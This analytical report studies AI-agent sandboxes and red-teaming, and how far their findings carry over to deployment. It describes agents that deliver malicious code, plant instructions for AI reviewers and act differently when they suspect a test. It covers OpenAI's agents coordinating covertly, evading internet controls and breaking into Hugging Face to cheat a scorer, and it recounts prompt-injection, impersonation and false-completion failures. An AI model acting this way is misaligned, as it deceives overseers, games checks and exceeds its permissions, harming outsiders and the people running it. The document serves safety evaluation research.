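In the replays, the model was told that it was dealing with real people on the live internet, which had been true in July but was now false. A copy that noticed this would have had a good reason to ignore the clarifications. But in only 9% of these runs did Mythos 5's reasoning include the possibility that its commands might be simulated, so such suspicion is unlikely to explain why all 25 copies went on attacking.

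The gap between what models say and what they do depends on the question they are asked. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. The wording of an interview after a sandbox incident can therefore change what the agent appears to have known.

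### Better training or better detection of tests?

The same team built 100 simulated hacking contests to find out how common the behaviour was. Each gave a model an authorised target and a history of failed attempts, and the researchers recorded whether it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The results of the model's commands were fabricated, and the researchers also recorded how often its reasoning included a statement that they were.

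| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

An agent's suspicions about its setting can push these rates up or down. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack because it expects no real victims, so the test will overstate the danger. The danger will be understated if a model holds back because it suspects an alignment evaluation and expects to be judged. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model may have attacked expecting no real victims, although the attacks still broke the rules of the task it had accepted.

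The newer Anthropic models' low rates of misaligned behaviour are hard to interpret because these models raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better aligned or better at recognising this kind of test. Mythos 5 seldom mentioned the possibility while working, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of cases.

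Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day as AISI. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct of Anthropic's model, Mythos 5, "a severe form of dishonesty" and counts unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic also examined the eight less serious runs. In six, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI systems that might review its code.

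The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that newer ones did much better. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI says that awareness of the test could explain it. Anthropic knows more about the training but has an interest in the more flattering explanation. Both explanations could be partly right, and neither organisation's analysis separates them.

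### Experiments that change the suspicion

To separate them, researchers have to change how strongly a model suspects a test and nothing else. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind on Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2. The environment offered the model an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs without any mention of testing, and in 7% with one added line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

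The author calls the result tentative, since the experiment used only one environment and the line that had seemed most telling in earlier work. But a fall of 27 percentage points is large, and it comes from a comparison rather than the model's own explanations. Fable 5.2 did exploit weak grading on an ordinary benchmark task, and the author's impression is that it lies and exploits such weaknesses about as often as Opus 5.5 does. Its good behaviour in obvious traps may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

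Suspecting a test can make a model more or less careful. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that some models refused harmful requests because they recognised a safety test, while others complied because they took the task for a hypothetical one. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* offers an explanation, based on tests with the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a request as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the request as a test of its limits.

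That gap could arise because some requests both look like ability tests and are easier to accept. So the researchers inserted a sentence of one kind or the other into reasoning that had not mentioned a test, and let the model continue. Ten of 11 such sentences moved compliance in the predicted direction. If each direction were an independent coin flip, at least ten would match the prediction about 0.6% of the time. The evidence covers one fairly small model, but it fits the July incident, in which Mythos 5 treated its surroundings as a puzzle that had to have a solution.

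In *Agents of Chaos*, trust in Natalie Shapira's research made the agent Mira more compliant, but Mira refused when it suspected a test of its security. A sandbox team that records only whether an agent mentioned a test would not distinguish between these episodes.

### Is a live sandbox less suspicious than other tests?

One argument for live sandboxes is that they give agents fewer reasons to suspect a test. The tools work, so there are no fabricated results to detect, and GPT-6 Astra's 89% shows that fabrication can be obvious to a strong model. The people make typos, forget what they asked for and stop replying over the weekend. Over several weeks, most of an agent's work can be ordinary email, whereas a benchmark item often contains little besides the temptation to misbehave.

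The July incident is a reason not to rely too much on this. Mythos 5 was using the real GitHub and writing to a real maintainer, and still concluded that the maintainer was staged. The task was a hacking contest, so the model could explain anything it came across as part of the contest. Real surroundings may not help much if the agent's central task is recognisably artificial.

On the other hand, constant probing could make sandbox agents more suspicious than deployed ones. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* probably faced far more attacks than most personal assistants do, and an agent with memory can accumulate evidence of them, as Doug did before it warned Mira about Shapira.

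Doug's warning, however, was about social engineering, not a test. An agent may refuse a request because it expects an attack or because it expects an evaluation, and the refusal looks the same either way. Heavy probing can produce either expectation. Wariness of attackers is useful in deployment and would develop there too if attacks were frequent, but good behaviour that depends on expecting an evaluation may disappear when the agent thinks one is unlikely.

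Deployed agents also sometimes suspect that nothing around them is real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a figure from OpenAI, whose models showed awareness of a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic. A sandbox therefore doesn't need agents that never suspect anything. It needs to know how much more they suspect than deployed agents do, and how much the suspicion changes their behaviour. If the effect of suspicion is the same in both settings, the error in a measured refusal rate is:

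(share of suspicious conversations in the sandbox − share in deployment) × (refusal rate when suspicious − refusal rate when not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents suspect a test in 30% of sandbox conversations and 1% of deployed ones, and that they refuse a certain attack 90% of the time when suspicious and 60% otherwise. The refusal rate would then be 69% in the sandbox and about 60% in deployment. If suspicion made no difference to refusals, the two rates would match however often agents suspected a test. None of the four main sandbox exercises reports how often agents suspected a test or how much suspicion changed their refusals.

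The error probably also grows with newer models. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. If somebody repeated *Agents of Chaos* with successors to its Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, and saw fewer failures, the improvement could have the same two explanations as Anthropic's.

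Successful attacks are less exposed to this problem than refusals. If an agent suspects a test and still leaks its owner's bank details, it has failed even though its suspicion should have made it more cautious. The failure is harder to interpret if the agent leaks the details because it thinks they are invented, especially in a sandbox, where they usually are. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend still treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, because models also call real situations simulated. That is reasonable for showing that a failure can happen. When estimating how often it happens, it would be safer to report these cases separately, since a deployed agent would less often have reason to think the details were invented.

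Researchers could use saved copies of an agent to measure directly how probing affects it. They could give one set of copies the memory of two weeks of attacks and another the memory of two weeks of ordinary work, then send both the same request. A difference in refusal rates would show that the history mattered, but not whether the agents had learned to expect attackers or examiners. Asking them could introduce the idea of a test to copies that had not considered it.

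## Which findings carry over to deployment?

The risk of another email assistant wiping its mail client as Ash did depends on whether it has the same weakness and similar access and safeguards. Ash took a destructive instruction from a person with no authority over it, so an assistant that acts on requests from anyone who writes to it shares the weakness. An assistant that can draft replies but can't run commands might agree to the reset but be unable to carry it out.

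The people around the agent and their motives also have to resemble those in the sandbox. Natalie Shapira kept pressing when Ash offered partial solutions, but a customer asking about an invoice would have no reason to. Finally, someone must still be running the same model and scaffold. Developers have released newer versions of the scaffold and both models in *Agents of Chaos*, but an agent that someone installed and forgot can keep running the old versions long afterwards.

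A finding about a mechanism can still apply when the people, permissions or software change, provided the new system works in the same relevant way. A failure rate holds under very few such changes, because it depends on all these conditions and on how often the agents suspect they are being tested.

### A setup the makers advise against

Shapira and colleagues departed from OpenClaw's defaults by giving their agents unrestricted command-line access, in some cases with administrator rights. They also opened the agents' chat channels to many people, against OpenClaw's advice. They call the result a "homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system". A critic could fairly say they tested a misuse of the product.

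This objection is weaker for the command line than for the chat. OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, a later page of the scaffold's documentation, states that commands intentionally run without approval prompts by default for a single trusted operator. Ash had less access than usual in one respect, because it ran on a separate virtual machine and could use only the services its owner had connected. An agent on its owner's laptop can by default reach all the files and passwords stored there.

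According to its documentation, OpenClaw supports one "trust boundary" per installation, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority to use its tools. By this rule, the mistake in the disclosure case was letting a stranger into Jarvis's channel, and Jarvis could be expected to help the stranger. The documentation describes most failures as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". OpenClaw normally acts on a report of manipulation only if the attacker also got past a control such as a login or a sandbox.

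The scaffold's makers and its red-teamers largely agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether to call it a vulnerability. It is still uncertain how many deployed agents take messages from people they shouldn't trust.

OpenClaw's guidance at first described a personal assistant with a single user, though it accepted an agent shared by one company team. Its later guidance expressly supports group chats and use by several people who trust one another. A university lab would probably have counted as such a group until someone invited its members to attack. A firm with twenty employees would also count, even if one of them is angry and about to leave. The exercise is a reasonable model of that employee's access, whether or not it is a good model of a stranger's.

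Many owners also ignore the intended setup. OpenClaw is meant to run locally, but Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) counted more than 21,000 installations exposed to the public internet on 31 January 2026. *ASTELD* (2026), which proposes a way of classifying agents, cites a count of over 500,000 in late March, more than 15,000 of them open to known attacks. The two counts may not use the same method. An exposed installation also doesn't necessarily chat with strangers, since whoever finds it may still need a password. Official advice is therefore a poor guide to practice, but the counts don't measure how many owners have made the particular choice that exposed Jarvis.

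User reports are closer to the sandbox's findings. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorted the weaknesses behind failures that OpenClaw users described. Access problems, such as agents exceeding their permissions, made up 35.3% of these weaknesses, and exposure of sensitive data made up 18.4%. One user's agent, connected to Discord and Telegram, began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. These percentages are shares of reported weaknesses, so they don't show how often agents fail. They probably also understate leaks, because owners can't report leaks they don't notice.

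Configuration can greatly change a failure rate. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) cites a test in which OpenClaw resisted 17% of attacks when no human had to approve its actions, and between 19% and 92% with an approval step. *Agents of Chaos* had no general approval step, so even a careful count of its failures would not have shown how often agents fail when their owners use one.

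### Which failures would better engineering remove?

Shapira and colleagues wanted to identify the risks that arise when people delegate power to agents, not to criticise an unfinished product. They write that the system was at an early stage, and they don't claim that its failures are beyond repair.

They divide the failures into two kinds. Contingent failures come from immature tools and design, and better engineering will probably remove them. Fundamental failures come from how agents based on language models work, and fixing them may require a different architecture. They think the main fundamental problem is that a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably separate them. They admit that the boundary between the two kinds is blurred and that some failures are partly contingent and partly fundamental.

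One way to test the division is to imagine a repair for each failure and ask what would remain. The last column lists judgements, since nobody has rerun the cases with these repairs.

| Failure | Possible repair | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ash wiped its mail client | A tool for deleting one message, and the owner's approval for destructive commands | Willingness to delete an owner's data for a stranger |
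| Ash accepted an impersonator's display name | A check of the account number before the message reaches the model | Obedience to harmful text that the real owner forwards |
| Ash adopted an outside document as its rules | A lock on the instruction files | Obedience to instructions in documents it reads for other reasons |
| Ash left permanent scripts running | A time limit set by the scaffold | False reports that a task is complete |
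| Ash revealed a secret's existence in a public channel | A label showing who can read each channel | Poor judgement about who should know what |

Every row has a remainder, which supports the idea that most failures have two layers. But in at least one case, the division assigns too much to the fundamental side. Shapira and colleagues attribute the impersonation across channels to the model's inability to tell instructions from data. Ash had already caught the same impersonator in the shared channel by his account number, and OpenClaw lists settings that match people by name among its insecure or dangerous options. The scaffold could have checked the account number itself, which would have stopped this attack without any change to the model.

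A fundamental cause also doesn't determine how often a failure happens. In Anthropic's tests, hidden instructions worked about fifteen times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5. Both models read instructions and data as one stream, so the gap must come from something else, such as training. Some attack will probably work on a future model with this design, but we can't estimate how often from the design alone.

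Shapira and colleagues also suspect that better scaffolds can't close the gap between what their agents attempted and what they understood. The agents installed software and changed their own configuration, but did not reliably notice when a task was beyond them and hand it back to the owner. Training might help more than scaffolding. OpenAI, for example, now rewards its models for recognising a broken task and asking for clarification or stopping. If that works, the gap was a limitation of early-2026 models and need not apply to all language models.

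Penetration testers draw a similar division but explain it differently. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) separates temporary bugs and design oversights in OpenClaw from a weakness it calls intrinsic. An agent normally runs with all its user's privileges and can alter its own code, so an attacker who misleads it could get it to switch off its own protections. The paper therefore attributes the problem to the agent's power, whereas Shapira and colleagues attribute it mainly to how the model reads text. The difference matters because an owner can't redesign the model but can give the agent less power. OpenClaw similarly recommends assuming that people can manipulate the model and limiting the damage.

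*AutoRedClaw* (2026), which automates attacks on OpenClaw and similar systems, found that scaffolds with more emphasis on security still had pronounced weaknesses to specific risks and did worse than OpenClaw in some categories. It also separates planting a lasting compromise in an agent from exploiting one later. One type of attack on OpenClaw succeeded 19.0% of the time at planting and 66.7% at exploiting. A test that gives every attacker a fresh agent could therefore miss much of the danger to an agent with weeks of memory.

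### An intrusion nobody staged

Sandbox researchers can compare their findings with a real incident from July 2026. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a very persistent research model that it never meant to release. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without open internet access. Some agents discovered they could leave notes for one another on a shared server that supplied software. They then got around the internet controls and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

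Hugging Face knew when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July that AI agents had carried out the intrusion, but not which model they used. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement five days later. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

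The agents were mostly trying to cheat on their test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the required answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained improperly. They hoped to find clues about this scorer at Hugging Face. They were wrong about the scorer, and submitting the answers would have been enough.

One agent became an important coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. A few refused to take part.

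According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. On average, one of these tasks was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to find the board, so the ratio may partly reflect the extra time they spent on hard tasks.

The investigators spent only six days on site, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse most of the material, and they can't rule out that it misled them. But they traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents or people who wrote them, and concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The broad counts are probably sound, but the accounts of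 particular agents' reasoning deserve more caution.

### What the AI Village had already seen

After OpenAI published its account, the AI Village's organisers compared it with their own records. They argued that many of the agents' behaviours had been visible in the Village for some time.

Some models had also appointed themselves leaders there, DeepSeek-V3.2 most readily and GPT-5.6 Sol least. This tendency did not track the models' general capability or good conduct. GPT-5.5 also cheated at the word game Wordle, and when the organisers set a goal of maximising a score over the summer, many agents spent time reasoning about how to manipulate the scoring.

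The closest match was that agents uncritically accepted instructions from other agents. In one Village exercise, the agents had to train a leader for themselves. GPT-5.5 proposed an inadequate specification, and Claude Opus 4.7 immediately agreed and expanded it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which one agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. Another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission.

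Two central features of the incident had no clear counterpart in the Village. Its agents did not resort to desperate measures when given goals they couldn't achieve, such as reducing global poverty. The organisers mention one partial exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which struggled with nearly every task and whose despair seemed to push it into misbehaviour. The organisers also had not seen agents abandon an assigned goal to benefit the group, though they say a closer search might find cases. Village agents did drift from their goals, but towards their own projects.

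The organisers admit that they picked observations to fit the incident, and with so many records they could probably have found parallels to very different incidents too. A parallel is stronger evidence the less we would expect it anyway. Leaders and a division of labour appear in most groups that share a large job, so finding them in both the sandbox and the incident is weak evidence. Uncritical acceptance is more specific, and it has some independent support from Microsoft's internal platform, where agents forwarded a malicious message and joined in a false accusation.

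The two mismatches concern much of what made the incident dangerous. Someone relying on the Village might have expected agents to cheat and to follow a self-appointed leader, but would have had little reason to expect hundreds of agents to break into another company over a test that many could not pass honestly.

The organisers say they were much less surprised than most people. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence about what had been surprising, and called the incident "absolutely wild". These reactions don't contradict each other, but a prediction written down before July would be much better evidence than either. In their comparison, the organisers cite earlier observations but no earlier prediction.

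### Why the same model behaved differently

The settings differed in ways that could explain the mismatches. The Village had 27 agents, each running a different model, while about 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same research model. Copies of one model may adopt one another's plans more easily. The larger group could also lose members in risky experiments and still continue, while the Village's 27 agents, with their separate personalities and memories, might be less inclined to attempt such experiments.

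Training differed too. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test's infrastructure and the serious forms of unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Some of this behaviour had earned rewards. The Village's organisers suggest that their agents stayed within bounds because nobody rewards or selects them for reaching their goals, and because the agents probably know this.

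Training can't be the whole explanation, however, because GPT-5.6 Sol was in both settings. In the Village, it was the least bossy model, and some GPT-5.6 agents were unusually cautious about contacting others. In OpenAI's tests, about 5% of the agents in the attack were Sol agents. The same model can behave well in one setting and badly in another, so good behavior in a sandbox doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere.

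Safeguards are an obvious possible explanation for the difference. The Village always keeps its agents' cybersecurity safeguards on and gives the agents an address to write to for help. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and given the agents no way to contact a researcher. It later built a test of how readily a model would compromise infrastructure. In preliminary experiments, this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and system prompt of a commercial product.

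A reduction of that size would make any rate from the unprotected setting useless for customers, but some danger would remain. As an invented example, suppose 5% of unprotected agents try to break out and the production setup cuts this to 0.05%. A company that runs 10,000 agents on similar tasks should still expect about five attempts. In July, one agent's request for help was enough to start the main message board.

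OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of events. That may be true of how its customers use the models. But the same report describes the tests as routine, and other companies run similar tests, so the conditions are less unusual than "outlier" suggests. There is also only one such event, and the agents on the board count as a single case because they influenced one another.

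Wijk and colleagues report that agents on the message board ran into impersonation and eventually developed a way to sign their messages cryptographically. *Agents of Chaos* describes a similar problem in Ash's trouble with a display name, a parallel the Village's organisers did not discuss. The problem arose among different models and in different software, and on the message board it arose without a human attacker. This is good evidence that the mechanism is general, at least where agents identify one another by names that anyone can type. The agents' remedy is also evidence that engineering can solve much of the problem.

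### Better agents, less money

Repeating an exercise a year later can show how stable its result is. In 2025 the Village's agents raised about $2,000 for charity. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, reports that the organisers gave much more capable agents the same goal in 2026, for a similar number of hours, and that they raised only $510.

The newer agents produced more impressive work, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but their audience had changed. People who followed the Village had been the main source of donations in 2025, when the chat was still open to them, and by 2026 an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty. The agents were also partly to blame. They had just spent a week talking to agents outside the Village, and they kept addressing most of their appeals to other AIs, which were a poor audience for a fundraiser.

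Tekofsky describes the Village as closer to anthropology than to a laboratory experiment, and rejects the conclusion, based on the total alone, that the agents had become about 75% worse at raising money. The $2,000 depended on the donors as well as the agents. In the same way, a count of successful attacks depends on the red-teamers as well as the agents.

A model's rank in the Village may reflect the other agents and its own history as well as its ability. Tekofsky warns that weaker agents sometimes derailed stronger ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had recorded so many interface errors in its memory that it expected its next misclick to be a software fault too, which a fresh copy might not have assumed. In a few experiments where one agent pursued a Village goal alone, it was typically about as effective as the whole group.

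### Nearly immune in one market

Comparisons are even harder when the model and the setting change together. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Microsoft test in a simulated marketplace, where malicious instructions worked on several smaller models but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was "nearly immune". The paper contrasts this with Microsoft's internal network, where a malicious message spread even though some of its agents ran GPT-5.

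The network ran on OpenAI's models and faced different attacks, so the contrast doesn't show that models that are safe on their own become unsafe in a network. Sonnet 4.5 might have refused to pass the message on. Huang and colleagues also write that such messages spread through more than 100 agents, but in Microsoft Research's original account the message reached only a test group of six.

Their own experiment is more informative because it changed much less. A seller valued its coffee beans at $4 each and a buyer valued them at $8, so any price in between benefited both. When GPT-5.1 played both roles for 1,000 rounds, every outcome was in that range.

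Huang and colleagues then used a language model and 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 unusual bargaining strategies for the buyer. In one, the buyer says its payment system is mathematically unable to pay more than $3 per bean. When the buyer used strategies like these, the seller sometimes accepted a loss.

A thousand rounds without a loss would normally put the true loss rate below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That limit held only for the ordinary bargaining in those rounds. A new kind of argument produced losses even though the model, the goods and the rules stayed the same. An agent that has resisted two weeks of attacks in a sandbox could likewise fail against a new kind of attack.

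### How well each kind of finding transfers

The grades below are judgements based on the cases in this section. Each applies only if the finding was sound within the sandbox.

| Kind of finding | How well it transfers | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism: how a failure comes about | Well | The deployed system handles instructions, identity or memory in the same way | Impersonation worked on Ash and later troubled OpenAI's agents |
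| Existence: a failure can happen | Fairly well, as a warning | The deployed agent has similar access, and no safeguard blocks a necessary step | An agent that can't run commands can't wipe its mail client as Ash did |
| Rate: how often it happens | Poorly | The model, configuration, people and level of suspicion all match closely | Human approval raised OpenClaw's resistance from 17% to anywhere between 19% and 92% |
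| Ranking of models | Poorly, unless the gap is large and recurs in several settings | Each model faces the same requests in the same scaffold, without interference from other agents | Sonnet 4.5's resistance in a marketplace leaves its place in a network unknown |
| Social dynamics among agents | Unevenly | The number of agents, mix of models, channels and incentives are similar | Uncritical acceptance of instructions appeared in both the Village and the intrusion, but risk-taking for the group appeared only in the intrusion |
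| Absence of failure | Worst of all | Deployment brings no new attacks, pressures or permissions | GPT-5.1 made no losing deals in 1,000 rounds, then made some when buyers used strange arguments |

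## How should a live sandbox exercise be designed?

Researchers should decide what they hope to claim before they set up any agents. Red-teamers need to be free to follow whatever turns up when the team is looking for unknown failures, but measuring a rate requires them to do comparable things. Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* similarly advises wargamers to start from the sponsor's problem and do no further design work until the sponsor can state one. It also recommends setting at most three or four objectives and leaving out anything that serves none of them.

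### Four purposes

| Purpose | Example of a claim | Who attacks | What stays fixed | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of unknown failures | An agent can destroy its owner's mail setup for a stranger | Varied people with an open brief | Very little | Distinct failures, confirmed in the logs |
| Test of a cause | The lack of a delete tool made the damage worse | The same script, or similar people, in each condition | Everything except the suspected cause | Independent copies or worlds that fail in each condition |
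| Estimate of a rate | Visitors like these obtain private data in one world out of five | People who resemble the expected visitors | The deployed configuration and the definition of failure | Failed worlds out of all worlds |
| Rehearsal of a response | Owners can stop a compromised agent within ten minutes | Staff who follow a script | The content and timing of the attack | Time until people notice, stop and repair the damage |

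Estimating a failure rate takes the most trials. If 8 of 16 worlds fail, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%. Narrowing that range to ten percentage points either side of the estimate would take about a hundred worlds.

A rehearsal mainly tests the people. The control group may have to compromise an agent itself, because otherwise the emergency might never happen. If it does, that agent's failure isn't evidence of how easily agents fail. The UK Ministry of Defence quotes advice from 1966 to choose one main objective for a wargame, either giving commanders experience or giving them information. A sandbox team that wants both should probably run the rehearsal separately, after collecting its other results.

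### Explore first, then replicate

Most teams want to find failures they had not imagined, then learn why or how often they happen. Two stages suit this better than a single exercise. In the first, red-teamers explore freely while the team regularly saves copies of the agents. In the second, the team selects a few of the failures and tries to reproduce them under controlled conditions, with fresh copies of the agents and new red-teamers.

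Allied Command Transformation recommends the same order for military analysis. It considers wargames most valuable early in a programme of studies and warns that they can't validate a plan by themselves. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) similarly treats live and controlled evaluations of agents as complementary, so neither can replace the other.

The second stage needs new data. The idea that a missing tool made the damage worse came from the incident in which Ash's email client was wiped, so the same conversation can't also test it. Some failures will probably not recur, because a team picks the most striking ones, and those are more likely than dull ones to have depended on unusual luck. The team should also set aside enough money for the second stage, because an open exercise can easily use up the whole budget.

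To study a failure within a single conversation, the team can restart one agent many times from a saved state. Studying failures that spread between agents requires running several sandboxes in parallel, which takes many more resources.

If the team then builds a safeguard, it should return to open exploration. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, concluded from its experiments on agent hijacking that evaluations need to adapt as developers defend against known attacks. Repeating the old attack can show whether the safeguard blocks it, but not whether a red-teamer would find a way around it.

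Some teams can skip a stage. A company that already knows which attack it is worried about can go straight to a controlled test, and a laboratory that only wants to warn people about a new kind of failure may need only the first stage.

### Recruiting and briefing the players

The first stage benefits from red-teamers with different training. In the second stage, the organizers should assign red-teamers to worlds at random, while keeping the mix of skills similar in each world. Otherwise the strongest attackers might all face the same version of the agent.

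Ordinary users are just as necessary in a test of a safeguard. A safeguard that blocked every outgoing message would prevent every leak by email but make the agent useless. The team therefore needs people who give the agents normal work, and a record of how much of it the agents finish. A few worlds without attackers would also show which failures happen without an attack. Otherwise, the team might blame an attacker for a false report that the agent would have made anyway.

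Allied Command Transformation wants qualified players and sees little scientific evidence that uninformed ones produce valuable insights. That requirement is reasonable for someone who plays a commander, but it doesn't apply to someone who plays an ordinary user in a sandbox, since many real users know little about how agents work.

Getting enough people online at the same time can be hard. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) describes Sandia National Laboratories' running of the online nuclear wargame discussed earlier. Each game needed only three players and the game had an audience of thousands, yet people complained of waiting several minutes without finding a match. The team announced playing times in advance and put its own members on "play duty", ready to join when someone was waiting. About a third of the players were unpaid members of the public, but most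 of the games recorded for research came from paid participants.

A sandbox team could also use scheduled shifts and paid participants. Staff who fill empty places are a bigger problem, because they know the hypothesis and may know the agents' weaknesses. If the team must use them, it should spread them evenly across the conditions and mark their conversations in the logs.

The instructions a team gives its red-teamers can also change the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found thirteen ways their instructions or setup differed. They then rewrote five real sets of instructions to name different harms, at three levels of detail, and gave all 45 versions to the same automated attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models.

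Feffer and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named either a broad type of harm or one very specific harm than when they named something in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions. The researchers varied the type and detail of the harm directly, but the examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so other differences between those texts could explain part of the second result. The attackers were language models, and people may react differently.

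The results are still a good reason to settle the wording of the briefs early. In the first stage, a team could give several groups different briefs to find more kinds of failure. In the second, every red-teamer should get exactly the same text, whichever version of the agent they face.

### Rules for the control group

The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a wargame's controllers can become its "dominant player", and tells them to intervene as lightly as they can. In a sandbox, the computer determines most outcomes, so controllers have fewer rulings to make, but they can still restart agents, change permissions, let people into channels and drop hints.

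Red-teamers should be free to try anything not on a written list of prohibitions. Each prohibition needs a reason, such as the law or the safety of outsiders, and convenience should rarely count as one. When the control group refuses a request, it should record what the red-teamer wanted to do, so that the agents are not credited with resisting an attack they never faced.

Downes-Martin and colleagues insist that Blue must be able to lose, and recommend written rules for judging outcomes that the sponsor approves before play. In a sandbox, this means nobody from the control group should rescue an agent because an attack is going too well. An owner may step in, because owners also supervise their agents in deployment, but a controller should do so only to protect people or repair broken equipment. The same person should not be both owner and controller. When Andy told Natalie Shapira how much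 space her messages were using on his server, he was acting more like a controller helping the attack than like an owner.

Red-teamers should get the same help in every world. If the control group tells a red-teamer in one world that an agent can read a shared folder, it should tell the red-teamers in the other worlds too. Technical repairs should follow the same rule, so that one condition does not end up with better-maintained agents.

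Someone outside the team should check these arrangements before the exercise starts. Allied Command Transformation assigns an analyst to look for bias, such as a weak adversary chosen to make the friendly side look good. A sandbox can also be biased the other way, since a laboratory that expects failures could leave out an ordinary safeguard. Downes-Martin and colleagues recommend an independent review board that can examine the assumptions, design and data collection. For a small university team, two sceptical colleagues from another department might be a realistic substitute.

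### What to freeze, reset and record

The team should keep the model, the scaffold and the agents' permissions the same throughout the second stage. A company that hosts a model can change it without warning, so the team should request a dated version where one exists. It should also run both conditions at the same time, so that an unannounced update affects all the worlds at once. If the conditions ran consecutively, an update might affect only the second condition. If a security flaw makes an upgrade unavoidable, the team should install it in every world at the same time.

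*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* argues that a fair comparison needs the same range of tasks, access rules, evaluator and resource budget, but that the agents may then take different paths. This suits a sandbox, where no two conversations will match. Tools for resetting an environment to the same starting conditions are also improving. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) offers more than 50 simulated environments that researchers can return to any chosen state, including one that an attacker has altered.

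Logs should be complete and easy to sort. In SIGNAL, every message went into one list, labeled by game, round, phase and player's turn. Whetzel and colleagues could then filter the list to see whether and how early a game had turned nuclear. A sandbox needs similar labels for the world, condition and person. It also needs to record what triggered each action and where each line in an agent's memory came from.

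Before the exercise, the team should write down which record will answer which question. NATO's handbook has a table for this that links each objective to its research questions, and each question to its data source. If one objective is to learn whether owners notice a leak, for example, the team will see when filling in the table that no log records what owners notice. They will have to ask the owners, preferably every day. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that people have long forgotten the details by the end of a wargame.

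Dstl (2019), the UK defence ministry's science laboratory, lists four rehearsals for a wargame: an internal playtest, a test of all the systems together, a test exercise and a full rehearsal. The systems test would probably have exposed the faulty scheduled jobs in *Agents of Chaos* before the red-teamers arrived. Testers should also try to complete each task by the permitted route. AISI added such a check after the July incident, when faulty instructions made some of its tasks look impossible.

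### Outcomes, judges and stopping rules

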